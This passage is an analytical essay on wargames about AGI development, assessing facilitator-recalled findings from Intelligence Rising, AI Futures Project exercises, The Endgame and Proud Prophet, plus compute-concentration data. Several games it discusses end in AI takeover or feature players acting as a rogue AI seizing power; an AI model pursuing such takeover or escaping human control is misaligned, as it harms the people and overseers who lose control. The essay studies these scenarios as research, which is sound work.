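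The evidence consists of what three facilitators remembered. Shahar Avin had run 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, with some run jointly. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any. To refresh each facilitator's memory, he prepared a document from the forms they had filled in after their own games. He also led a discussion in which the facilitators agreed on three questions: which insights decision-makers needed to hear, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how the facilitators' own views had changed.

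Each facilitator wrote a list of answers alone. Saeri put the answers on virtual sticky notes, and the facilitators worked together to sort them into twelve clusters of recurring features and name each cluster. Writing the lists separately was sensible because it kept one confident person from setting the agenda at the start.

However, the facilitators' memories were not independent. They had designed the game together and regularly exchanged lessons from their sessions, so two of them might remember the same pattern because one had pointed it out to the other. They also acknowledge that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, that clients paid them for some of the games, and that as designers and facilitators they steered the stories, sometimes unintentionally.

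There were too few written records to correct faulty memories. Of the 43 games, facilitators had completed forms for only 17 and had written reports for clients after about a quarter, so at least 15 or so games had neither.

In a study with coded outcomes, researchers would define in advance an event such as the collapse of a treaty. Two people who had not run the games would then read each game's record, decide separately whether the event occurred, and compare their answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did none of this and do not claim to have. They mostly report frequencies with words such as "often" and "usually", which may mean different things for different patterns. People also remember dramatic games better than dull ones, so the facilitators could easily overestimate how often games ended in a sudden attack.

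Other researchers have shown that more complete records are possible. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames, told the Hoover Institution that when she published a series of games she had run for three years, she had to release its design details and all its data so others could replicate it. She added that the US Department of Defense generally does not do this.

The study's strength is the variety of its groups. The players came from four AI companies, two insurance companies, seven think tanks or NGOs and many courses and student societies, among others. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their expertise made the moves more realistic, but very few games tested how people without that background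 would play.

### What the facilitators saw repeatedly

More than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn. The facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each team's system, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If three systems each had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, all three would be safe only about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). So a close finish is more dangerous for everyone than a clear lead, as long as the risks are independent. The game may not show how often real races would finish so closely, because its teams advanced along the same path of technologies and the facilitator sometimes announced a breakthrough publicly, which helped those behind to catch up.

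The players also formed blocs along national lines. Those playing China and its technology company spent most of their turns at the same table and planned their actions together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and hadn't asked them to cooperate. American companies usually sided with the US government too, but they acted without its knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did with theirs. No rule required any of this, so the blocs are more informative than the close finishes. However, the players were mostly Western, so the blocs are evidence of what those players believe about Chinese companies, and players from Shenzhen might behave differently.

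Cooperation was difficult and usually came about when a government nationalised a company or formed a partnership with it. Nationalisation was easier in China, partly because the facilitators made American attempts pass additional checks representing opposition in Congress or legal challenges from the company. In the few games where the actors agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with substantial AI research chose to defect. The question may have prompted some players to consider cheating, but real governments would presumably think of it themselves.

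In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from completing its AI. The facilitators say they now worry much more about such a war than when they started. They think the trailing state feels justified in attacking because it has no guarantee that it will keep its independence once the leader has won. This explanation is plausible and fits the players' behaviour, but the facilitators do not describe any games where they added such a guarantee to see whether the attacks stopped.

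Most strikingly, the facilitators report that no team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many players knew about AI safety and spoke about it in character, so one would expect them to be unusually cautious. The result is also easier to remember accurately than a general impression, because the facilitators asked a definite question and received a definite answer. Even so, the Singapore Agreement game, which was probably one of the 43, looks like an exception, because China spent years testing its AI services before deploying them. The facilitators may have had a good reason not to count it, since China had already won by then, but a written definition of what counted as a delay would have made this clear.

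In games that went well, however, players often paused development before reaching AGI, which gave them time to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators saw this prevent catastrophes but admit that it may be less realistic. Avin and colleagues had noticed something similar by 2020. In almost all their games, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous, and agreements were easier to reach when cooperation began early or when the players recognised a common threat. The similarity between the two reports is mildly reassuring because the rules had changed in between, but the same three people wrote both, so the second is not an independent confirmation.

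In most games, the companies moved faster than governments could respond. This pattern deserves much less weight because the facilitators say they designed the game to work this way unless governments acted early, which few players did.

The study gives fair support to the claim that certain patterns recur in Intelligence Rising with players of this kind, but it does not establish how often. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sometimes go further, as when they advise readers that good futures "almost always require coordination" between competitors. That may well be true, but the study's evidence for it is how the facilitators decided their games should end.

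### A story that everyone knows

*Wargaming AGI Development* defends such games without relying on any of these patterns. Its author had been reading the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's debates about AI from late 2021, in which people kept asking each other for concrete situations to illustrate their views. A wargame produces such situations. The author accepts that it can't yet predict what will happen, because nobody has a good model of how AGI will develop, whereas military games can rely on established models of war.

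The benefit would come in the discussion after the game. Everyone who played knows what happened and knows that the others know it too, so nobody has to describe an imaginary world before the argument can start. After the Singapore Agreement game, the facilitator objected that a real Alphabet could have hidden its research, a precise objection to one step that the other players could answer immediately. The author also points out that most discussions of AGI consider one factor at a time for clarity, while research, diplomacy and secrecy all affect each other in a game.

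In the comments, a sceptic replied that AI was too speculative for such games to be useful and that it would be very hard to design scenarios that taught much, although running many under different assumptions might help. The author agreed that games about AI are far more speculative than military ones but still thought they were worthwhile because they made conversations faster and more transparent. This seems right, because even an unrealistic story can help two people find out where they disagree. But the same defence applies to written scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which can give thousands of readers a common story. Players of a game can also ask the person who made a disputed decision why they made it.

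## The case that weaker actors can be left out

A game with four organisations leaves out almost all of AI's stakeholders. That does little harm if the missing parties could not have changed the outcome, and the usual reason for thinking so is that power over AI is concentrated. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A few actors control most of the computing power, the money and the access to political leaders.
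2. Whoever controls these things decides how events turn out.
3. The concentration lasts for the whole period that the game covers.
4. A game with only those few actors is therefore a fair approximation of the world.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept something close to the opening claim. One lesson they want policymakers to hear is that the power to steer AI is "very unequally distributed", partly because the most advanced models need so much computing power. The fullest version of the argument comes from a discussion of two AI Futures Project exercises, and what happened in them also helps to test it.

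### A cautious America and a cautious China

One person played in both games. The first game followed a scenario close to the organisation's "Plan A", in which the American government is more competent and much more worried about AI than the players expect the real one to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In "Optimal China", the competent and worried government was China's. It considered both a catastrophe caused by AI and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players, including those representing the AI laboratories, the safety community and Europe, acted roughly as they expected the real actors to. China could not bring about a pause, and the AIs won easily.

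The participant explained the difference by what each country would get without a deal. The United States would basically win the race and China would lose it, with both facing some risk of an AI takeover. So when the Americans proposed a pause, China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, but when China proposed one, it had nothing to offer an American government that did not mind the risk.

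The deal a leading country should accept depends heavily on how likely it thinks an AI takeover is. Suppose it values winning at 1 and a takeover at 0, expects to win any race that does not end in a takeover, and believes that a deal would remove the danger. If it puts the risk of a takeover at *r*, racing is worth 1 − *r*. A government that puts the risk at 40 per cent should accept any deal worth more than 0.6, while one that puts it at 5 per cent should hold out for more than 0.95. The country behind values its rival's victory at *v*, so racing is worth (1 − *r*)*v* to it. In "Optimal China", *v* was close to zero, and China would have accepted almost any deal.

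The comparison supports the claim that outcomes depend on power, because caution led to a pause only when the stronger country was cautious. But it consists of only two runs, and chance set the AI's goals, as in Adler's game. Friendlier goals might have saved the humans in "Optimal China" without any pause.

China also failed to win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. Brazil is not among the actors that the participant listed, so the facilitator probably decided that it was afraid. That makes the episode less convincing as evidence that weaker countries simply follow stronger ones. A person playing Brazil might have made the same choice, or might have asked both sides what they would offer for its support.

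One of the organisers thought China had played too timidly and wanted to rerun the game with China pushing harder for a deal early on. China had little time, since play began only about nine months before superintelligence. A bolder China could have tried to make racing less attractive to the Americans. If it had a 40 per cent chance of destroying the American data centres, and the Americans put the takeover risk at 5 per cent, racing would be worth about 0.57 to them (0.6 × 0.95). They should then prefer a deal worth 0.6, which they would have refused without the threat. For this threat to work, China would need missiles and a convincing willingness to use them, but its share of the world's AI chips would hardly matter.

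### Millions of AIs or a handful

A commenter on the participant's account objected that the game had too few AIs. The commenter argued that many of an AI's goals will come from its system prompt (the instructions its operator gives it), while the values trained into the model will mostly set limits, so copies of the same model can have different goals. The commenter expected thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, and thought one to four was a steep reduction.

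A participant in the game replied that there were indeed thousands or millions of AI factions, but with very unequal resources. The AIs running in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt and worked together for OpenAI's goals. They made up about 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and at one point slightly more than half. The five largest factions held roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The participant therefore thought it reasonable, as a first approximation, to treat the world as having one to four AI factions, along with many minor ones that could cause trouble or give warnings but had little power.

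The same simplification appears in written scenarios. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* opens in early 2027 with a four-way race, in which three companies are the dominant developers in the United States. The reply was only about AIs, but its reasoning would apply equally to governments and companies.

The 90 per cent figure describes the game's world and cannot show that the real world is similar. It also depends on counting all the AIs in one company's data centres as a single faction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about equally between research and serving roughly a billion users. The copies that serve users follow both the users' instructions and OpenAI's. A company with 20 per cent of the world's AIs has a faction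 of 10 per cent if only half of them work for the company's own aims.

The reply is more convincing when a company keeps its best model to itself. This happened during one phase of "Optimal China", when a single AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the others. Even then, a faction could split, because AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict. During a power struggle at an American laboratory, who physically controlled the computers and wrote the prompt became important. A few employees who owned none of the chips could have redirected the largest faction in the game.

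### How concentrated computing power is

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other AI developer. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. The estimates for the next four are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some of these figures are very uncertain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

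Together the five used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the capacity then operating worldwide at roughly 16 million, so their share was about 38 per cent. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the world total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to about half. Both shares are far below the 90 per cent in the game. The remaining capacity probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and other uses such as recommending videos.

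But the game takes place shortly before superintelligence, and by then the largest developers may have a much larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic kept outgrowing the world total by this much, their joint share would rise from 20 per cent to about 80 per cent within five years. If all five developers grew as fast, their share would rise from 38 per cent to about 68 per cent in two years and 91 per cent in three. These figures are illustrations, and investment may not keep growing so fast, but they make the game's 90 per cent plausible.

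Concentration also depends on what one counts. Epoch AI finds that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its figures for large groups of AI chips show that about three-quarters of their performance was in the United States in May 2025 and 15 per cent was in China, with Germany, Japan and France far behind. Stanford HAI (2026), a university AI institute, says the manufacture of leading AI chips depends almost entirely on TSMC in Taiwan.

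| What is counted | Largest holders | Their share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used, end of 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory, SpaceXAI | Probably under half | Epoch AI |
| Computing power owned, late 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of AI chip clusters by country, May 2025 | United States and China | About 90% | Epoch AI |
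| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC | Almost all | Stanford HAI |

A designer who includes "the few actors with the computing power" could therefore end up with several different lists. The case for leaving others out is strongest in a game between governments, because the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the total computing power. It is weaker in a game between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's estimated total. A game that includes Anthropic but not Amazon leaves out a company that could switch off much of Anthropic's research.

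Computing power alone would not produce the usual list of actors. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's present share at around 11 per cent, about as much as OpenAI used, yet nobody concludes that the two are equally powerful. Designers already count other kinds of power, since they include China partly because it has an army, nuclear weapons and a government that can direct its companies. They would need to count these other kinds of power for the countries they leave out as well.

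### What an actor with few chips can do

During "Optimal China", conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan became even more important, because a month of its production was now a larger fraction of what remained. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s and Taiwan makes another 2 million a month, or 10 per cent of the existing stock. If strikes destroy three-quarters of the stock but leave the factories alone, a month's production is 40 per cent of what remains, and whoever receives the next three months' production will have more than everyone else's surviving chips combined.

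The participant pointed out that this could happen without a war. A new kind of AI might be far more efficient but need a different type of chip. Existing data centres would then lose much of their value, and the companies that owned them would have to compete for new chips along with everyone else.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that Taiwan did not determine the outcome of Intelligence Rising, although it often came up and most uses of military force before the end of a game were over the island. Disruptions to chip supplies slowed AI development without stopping it. This can be reconciled with the previous finding if the disruptions mainly cut off new chips. A laboratory can keep using the chips it already has, so a blockade hurts it gradually, but once it has lost its data centres it depends entirely on new production.

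Taiwan does not necessarily need a player. The great powers can fight over its factories without Taiwan's decisions making any difference, and a facilitator can track how many chips the factories produce. But Taiwan does need a player if its government or TSMC has a real choice, such as whom to supply after the strikes or whether to disable the factories before an invasion. The concentration argument is no reason to ignore such choices, because Taiwan is the strongest actor in the world in chip manufacturing.

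Even the 10 per cent that the reply assigned to minor factions could be a lot of computing power. Ten per cent of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI used. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with 1 million could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. If this capacity belongs to thousands of people with different aims, they will probably lose any contest with the leaders. But a group could build a dangerous AI without winning such a contest, because the computing power it needs does not rise just because OpenAI has more.

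Access to leaders is even less closely tied to computing power. Leaders may rely on AI advisers, as they did in "Optimal China", and advising one president takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to serve a billion people. A minor AI that the president trusted could therefore have a larger share of influence than of computing power. A game that used a single figure of 90 per cent for both access and computing power would not show this.

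### Concentration in a race and in a pause

The gap between countries seems likely to last. Europe 2031 assumes, in line with unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, that China's share will rise only to about 15 per cent by 2031, with Europe at around 5 per cent and the rest of the world at 11 per cent. That would leave the United States with about 69 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China therefore depends heavily on foreign chips. Epoch AI also finds trade data consistent with smugglers having brought more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

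The order among the leading companies is less stable. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the computing power SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025. A game that began before the agreement could easily have included the wrong company as an independent competitor.

Weaker developers are much closer to the leaders in what their models can do than in how many chips they have. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

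More recent estimates vary widely. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models had taken to match earlier scores by closed ones. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia and American laboratories are getting better at stopping rivals from training models on their models' answers. All these comparisons use models the public can see, so they understate the lead of any laboratory that hides its best model.

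In a race like the one in "Optimal China", a lead of even a few months can be decisive. The game began nine months before superintelligence, so a developer that started nine months behind would still lack superintelligence when the leader achieved it. A developer four months behind could compete but would probably lose. A designer who expects such a race has a fairly good reason to leave out the developers of open-weight models.

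Weaker actors matter more during a pause. If the leading laboratories stop and a developer four months behind does not, it will catch up in about four months, or perhaps later if it is short of chips. The American players in the Singapore Agreement game had this problem when companies outside their deal continued their research. Publicly available AIs had little effect on the outcome of "Optimal China", but one person discussing the game said they could have changed it if there had been a pause. The argument for leaving out weaker actors is therefore weakest in games like "Plan A", where the humans won.

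The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a written scenario that it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, lists the most common criticisms, which include that America would never do this and that China wouldn't either. If these critics are right, long pauses are unlikely and the weaker developers will have less time to catch up.

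But a designer who wants to explore such a pause cannot assume that they are right. The two governments could slow everyone else down by controlling the supply of chips, but they could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded. A game that covered all ten years with only the American and Chinese governments and their leading companies would have to assume that no one else caught up in that time, when by most current estimates the best open-weight developers need less than a year.

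## The case for large games with many participants

A ten-year pause would give chipmakers, smaller governments and the developers of open-weight models time to make their own decisions. A designer exploring such a pause can leave all those decisions to the facilitator or find people to make them. In a full-scale game, dozens or hundreds of participants play many separate actors, and a staff runs the game.

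Schelling's argument from surprise seems to favour large games. If it takes another person to think of the move a planner has missed, a larger group should miss fewer moves. Suppose each player has a 5 per cent chance of thinking of a particular move. If the players think independently, someone in a group of 12 will think of it about 46 per cent of the time, and someone in a group of 40 about 87 per cent of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because people who work in the same field tend to overlook the same things. The player who thinks of the move must also have a character who could act on it.

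A larger game can have more actors, more players representing each actor, more expertise, and slower and less complete communication. A game with hundreds of participants may have only some of these features, so it helps to consider the effect of each one separately.

### What more people can add

With more actors, alliances can shift. A 1964 US government game about Vietnam at times split the United States' opponents into teams for North Vietnam, the Viet Cong, China and the Soviet Union. Against four teams, American players can look for an offer that the Soviet team would welcome and the North Vietnamese team would hate, instead of only asking what a single opponent will accept. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* raises the concern that including only the United States and China "perhaps presupposes conflict between them", and favors a small group of major powers whose alliances can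 change.

When several people play one government, they can disagree about what it should do. This happened in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, where participants advised a single simulated US government on how to respond to an AGI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that the advice depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. If one person had played the whole government, the exercise would have explored only that person's idea of AGI.

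Internal disagreement can make an agreement harder or easier to reach. Suppose each official independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a treaty. Three officials who must all agree will approve it only 51 per cent of the time, but if a majority is enough, they will approve it 90 per cent of the time. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks treat it as an open question whether playing in teams makes people more or less aggressive, so designers should not assume that larger teams will make a game more peaceful.

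A large game can also include more kinds of experts. A dozen people who know AI well may include nobody who knows how long a damaged chip factory takes to recover or how Chinese leaders would debate a treaty. The benefit depends partly on whether experts play more realistically than other people, and partly on their roles, since a chip engineer who plays a finance minister will have little chance to use their knowledge of chips.

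Communication is slower in large games because nobody has time to talk to everyone. In a game with 13 factions, one person who spends five minutes with each of the other 12 needs an hour. Three teammates can divide up the conversations and finish in 20 minutes, but each hears only a third of them, and the team needs more time to compare notes. Misunderstandings and rumours can arise this way without the designer writing them into the scenario.

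Small games, in which everyone can easily talk, may therefore make cooperation look easier than it is. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* describes a game in which more communication led AI agents to cooperate more. But these agents always told the truth about their actions, and the experimenters had not yet tested what would happen if the agents could deceive each other or not communicate at all. People may also behave differently from AI agents.

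Organisers can get some of these benefits from a small game by inviting different experts, or by putting teams in separate rooms and delivering their messages late. Smith and colleagues needed only 11 to 14 people to fill a National Security Council committee. A designer needs a large group to represent many actors with several people playing each. Ten governments and companies with four people each require 40 players.

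### The Endgame and a proposed megagame

The Endgame, D. Scott Phoenix's game for about 40 players, had many three-person factions, including AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American and Chinese governments, and "Capital", which represented investors. In each of three rounds, the players made deals and chose their actions, and the game master decided the results. In the Berkeley trial, the United States and China went to war early.

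The deals had little substance because nobody kept count of what each faction owned. OpenAI could release a new model just by announcing it, and nothing in the rules would have stopped it from promising the same data centre to two partners. Players also could not easily tell what the game master would allow, for example whether one action was enough to build new chip factories in Texas.

They were also confused about whether the faction called "The AI" was a superintelligence acting for itself or people misusing powerful models whose safety restrictions they had removed. A dozen people at one table could have settled this with one question, but players in a crowded room can go on for some time with different ideas of who their opponent is.

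The designer who attended the trial concluded that the concept was good but the game too thin, and proposed a "megagame", a live event for dozens of players in teams. Five resources would limit what factions could do: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. OpenAI could still give a partner half its computing power, but it would then have less for training its own models. Deals would use up resources, and players could check whether a faction had enough to keep its promise.

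The proposal would also give people in the same company different jobs. The chief executive would allocate resources, the chief technology officer would train models, and the chief operating officer would deal with other companies. The chief operating officer could then promise a rival that the company would slow down while the chief technology officer kept training models. The Endgame did not divide powers this way among the three people in a faction.

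Investors would play as individuals, because one might want to sell shares in Google to invest in OpenAI while another cared only about military AI. The designer found the public hardest to represent. Spectators might vote, found companies or form violent anti-AI groups. Alternatively, a few players might lead labour, human rights and anti-AI movements. Another player could run the news, as in the megagame Watch the Skies!, where one person interviews the others and writes hourly reports. Most players would then learn about events from someone who had heard about them second-hand, as real governments often do.

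At first, the people playing the AI would mostly watch. They would gain abilities as companies released stronger models, and nobody else would know exactly what they could do. In a comment on the proposal, one reader suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, so that the AI could think faster than the human players. When Adler played a rogue AI alone, his plans were limited to what one person could devise. An audience would partly solve this problem by contributing many more ideas, though they would still be human ideas.

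The designer hopes to collect data, educate the public and entertain the players, but acknowledges that these aims may conflict. The designer writes that a game without victory conditions would feel more scientific, but that players need some way to win to enjoy it. In the Singapore Agreement game, a player knowingly made a worse choice to keep the competition fun, so researchers who want to use a run as evidence have good reason to leave out victory conditions.

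### Animal advocates in an AI race

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a wargame about AGI and animal welfare. The group was too small for a full-scale game, but the organisers, Sentient Futures, included unusually many kinds of actor. They adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise, which they had already run once unchanged. Alongside governments and AI companies, people played meat producers, alternative protein makers, animal advocates, funders and the media. The organisers matched roles to participants' expertise, and the game took four rounds and three hours.

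The story began in January 2029, when China introduced Golden Wing, an AI-controlled system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates ran huge campaigns against it in Africa, but consumers cared more about cheap and reliable food. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells. Most other countries adopted more alternative proteins as the game went on, partly because they feared war and wanted secure food supplies.

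The added roles produced events that would be unlikely in a game with only governments and AI companies. Employees of AI companies who sympathised with animals became very rich and gave the animal rights movement hundreds of millions of dollars. Advocates organised a briefly successful strike by vegan employees at a major AI company over its work for animal farming. Then American companies achieved AGI, the employees became replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them.

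The strike suggests that employees may lose their influence over an AI company once its systems can do their work. This matters well beyond animal welfare, and a designer who gives each company a single player is likely to miss it, because that player has no staff who can refuse to cooperate.

In Adler's game, one person played the entire AI safety ecosystem. In the Warsaw game, the animal movement had internal divisions that affected what happened to it. Welfare groups and animal rights groups formed a coalition early on, and this coalition became essential when major funders stopped supporting the rights groups and the US government took away some organisations' non-profit status. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the US president, and part of the public treated the attacker as a kind of hero.

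None of this seems to have changed the main course of events. The United States tightened chip export controls, a brief agreement to pause AI progress collapsed, and the game ended with the United States and China apparently heading for a world war. The organisers had run an earlier version of the animal game at another conference, and one participant found it striking that both games ended with the two countries in escalating conflict and animal welfare pushed aside.

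Two games are too few to show that the added actors could not have mattered, especially as the organisers did not replay either game without them. The organisers thought players had spent too many of their actions on the AI race, and said that next time they would require more actions to concern animals. One participant thought it essential for the advocates to prepare a strategy beforehand, which they had not done. A better-prepared movement might have had more influence, at least on governments that needed public support.

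The game was useful to animal charities even if they had no effect on the race, because it showed how the race might affect their work. The participants left doubting campaigns that take years to build public pressure and placed more value on good relations with AI companies. A designer who wants to know only who wins the race would have a reason to leave the charities out, and would then learn nothing about how the race might affect them.

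Europe had much more to do than in The Endgame, from which Phoenix had removed it. It blocked Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, and China responded by offering a cage-free version. Europe also made a deal to supply China with chip components after the American export controls. Europe may therefore have been idle in The Endgame partly because of the decisions that game offered it.

The participants had useful expertise in some areas but lacked it in others. In the game, the Chinese government tried to move people from pork to chicken, which needs less feed, but people resisted because pork is important in Chinese culture. Food specialists are more likely to think of this than AI specialists. But several teams confused AI tools built for one job with AGI. For example, they tried to use software for developing alternative proteins to decide whom to target with their advocacy.

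### Proud Prophet

In 1983, the US government ran a secret wargame called Proud Prophet with far more people and preparation than any of these AI games. Schelling had proposed it to Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, in November 1981. The organisers then spent a year and a half on scenarios, rules, a test run and a separate game about industrial mobilisation. According to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a US Army War College article, several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies took part. They played around the clock for 12 days, spread over seven weeks. The American side used real war plans, and the Soviet side used Soviet plans as American experts understood them.

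Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, secretly made the final decisions for the American side through stand-ins. Weinberger thought players would behave differently if they knew he was involved. He also feared a leak would alarm the Soviet Union at a tense time.

The war began with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO needed four days to find out who was responsible. When Soviet and allied forces began to break through NATO's lines, Weinberger ordered the use of 11 small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar strikes. Both sides used a hotline to explain their actions, but neither trusted the other, and the strikes became larger and reached further behind the front. Weinberger finally ordered a general nuclear attack, and by the end of the game half a billion people had died in the simulated war.

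The hotline shows how poor communication can affect a game. According to the after-action report, signals that one side thought were clear were hard for the other to understand. If two people had played the leaders at a single table, each could have asked the other what a strike meant and watched their reaction. The game might still have ended in nuclear war, but the players would have had more chances to avoid it than the real leaders would.

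Proud Prophet had many participants but few actors, because it was mainly a contest between two sides. The organisations listed as taking part were all American, so no West German official was there to object to nuclear shells landing in West Germany. The game is therefore good evidence for including real staffs, real plans and realistic communications, but much weaker evidence on whether a game of AI development needs more countries and companies.

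The escalation may not have required several hundred people either. The American side followed NATO's existing doctrine, which started with direct defence, moved to deliberate escalation and ended with a general nuclear response. A small group following the same doctrine could easily have escalated the same way. *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, argues that the rapid escalation should not have surprised anyone, because nuclear weapons leave little room for subtle strategy.

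It evidently surprised the people in charge. Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, reports that Weinberger and Vessey rejected many strategic ideas as irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning (firing missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack). They had also assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but the Soviet team retaliated massively.

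The evidence for these effects is thin. It comes mostly from Bracken and from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and acted as Weinberger's stand-in, so both had reasons to remember it as important. The government has released the after-action report only with heavy redactions, and the published parts omit the findings and their real-world implications, as War Room points out. Americans also played the Soviet side, so the massive retaliation shows what American experts expected of Soviet leaders, who might have acted differently.

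Bracken's account of what Weinberger learned is more believable because it is more modest. He thinks the main lesson was that the government was badly unprepared for a crisis because it did not understand how one would develop. Schelling had told Weinberger before the game that senior leaders were unprepared. If Bracken is right, Proud Prophet convinced Weinberger of something Schelling had been unable to make vivid to him. That could well justify the effort of a large game when the official it convinces is the person who would give the order, although a small game with Weinberger in it might have done the same.

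A wargame with powerful players does not necessarily influence policy. The players in the Vietnam games of the 1960s included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The games correctly predicted that bombing would fail, but the Hoover Institution notes that there is little evidence they affected American policy.

### What a large game costs

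Office-holders have little time to play, so every morning during Proud Prophet, Karber went to the Pentagon or telephoned to tell Weinberger and Vessey what had happened and ask what they wanted to do. Few organisers of AI games could arrange this for even one minister. They would also need space and staff. The designer of the proposed megagame expects to need a large venue, several display screens, custom components and perhaps new software, and worries about funding and about building it all alone.

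Each additional faction also gives the game master another plan to judge. The Endgame had three rounds of about 30 minutes each. If 13 factions act in a round and the game master spends half the round on rulings, each faction gets about 70 seconds. That may be enough to decide whether a company can release a model, but it is not enough to work out how China would respond to a new American law, let alone how that response would affect the other 11 factions.

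AI can help with this, but so far it has not made careful adjudication fast. War Room (2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in which teachers used a language model to help judge the students' moves. Each turn, the students handed in a written plan, usually five to ten pages long, and briefed the teachers for half an hour. One teacher could report the main results immediately, but the detailed report took another 30 to 60 minutes. Three rounds at that pace would mean waiting one and a half to three hours for full results, at least as long as the whole of The Endgame.

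Several facilitators can share the work, but they have to agree on what is happening in the game. If one lets the US government seize an AI company while another lets the same company sell itself to foreign investors, they have to reverse one of those decisions, and players may already have acted on it. A small game with one facilitator has fewer such contradictions, but it depends more on that person's opinions.

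Large games are also hard to repeat, so researchers usually see only one outcome. Phoenix planned to present The Endgame to AI executives at a conference that week and then never run it again. The 200 people needed for a game on the scale of Proud Prophet could instead fill 16 games of 12 players, which would give researchers a much better idea of whether an event was typical.

A large game can take little of each player's time. The participant who had tried both games felt they had learned about as much from The Endgame as from the much longer AI Futures exercise. The Endgame used 60 hours of players' time (40 people for an hour and a half), and AI Futures used 72 (12 people for six hours). If other players had the same experience, more people learned from The Endgame for roughly the same total effort. But the same participant disliked the improvised rulings in both games, and adding players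 makes careful rulings harder unless the organisers also add capable facilitators.

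## The case that games return their designers' assumptions

Sceptics think a wargame's result may mainly reflect what its designers and facilitator already believed. The designers choose the situation, the actors and the rules, and the facilitator decides what works. A facilitator with a minute to judge a plan will mostly fall back on existing beliefs about politics and technology. The objection applies equally to games for three people and games for three hundred.

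### Levine's critique and the replies

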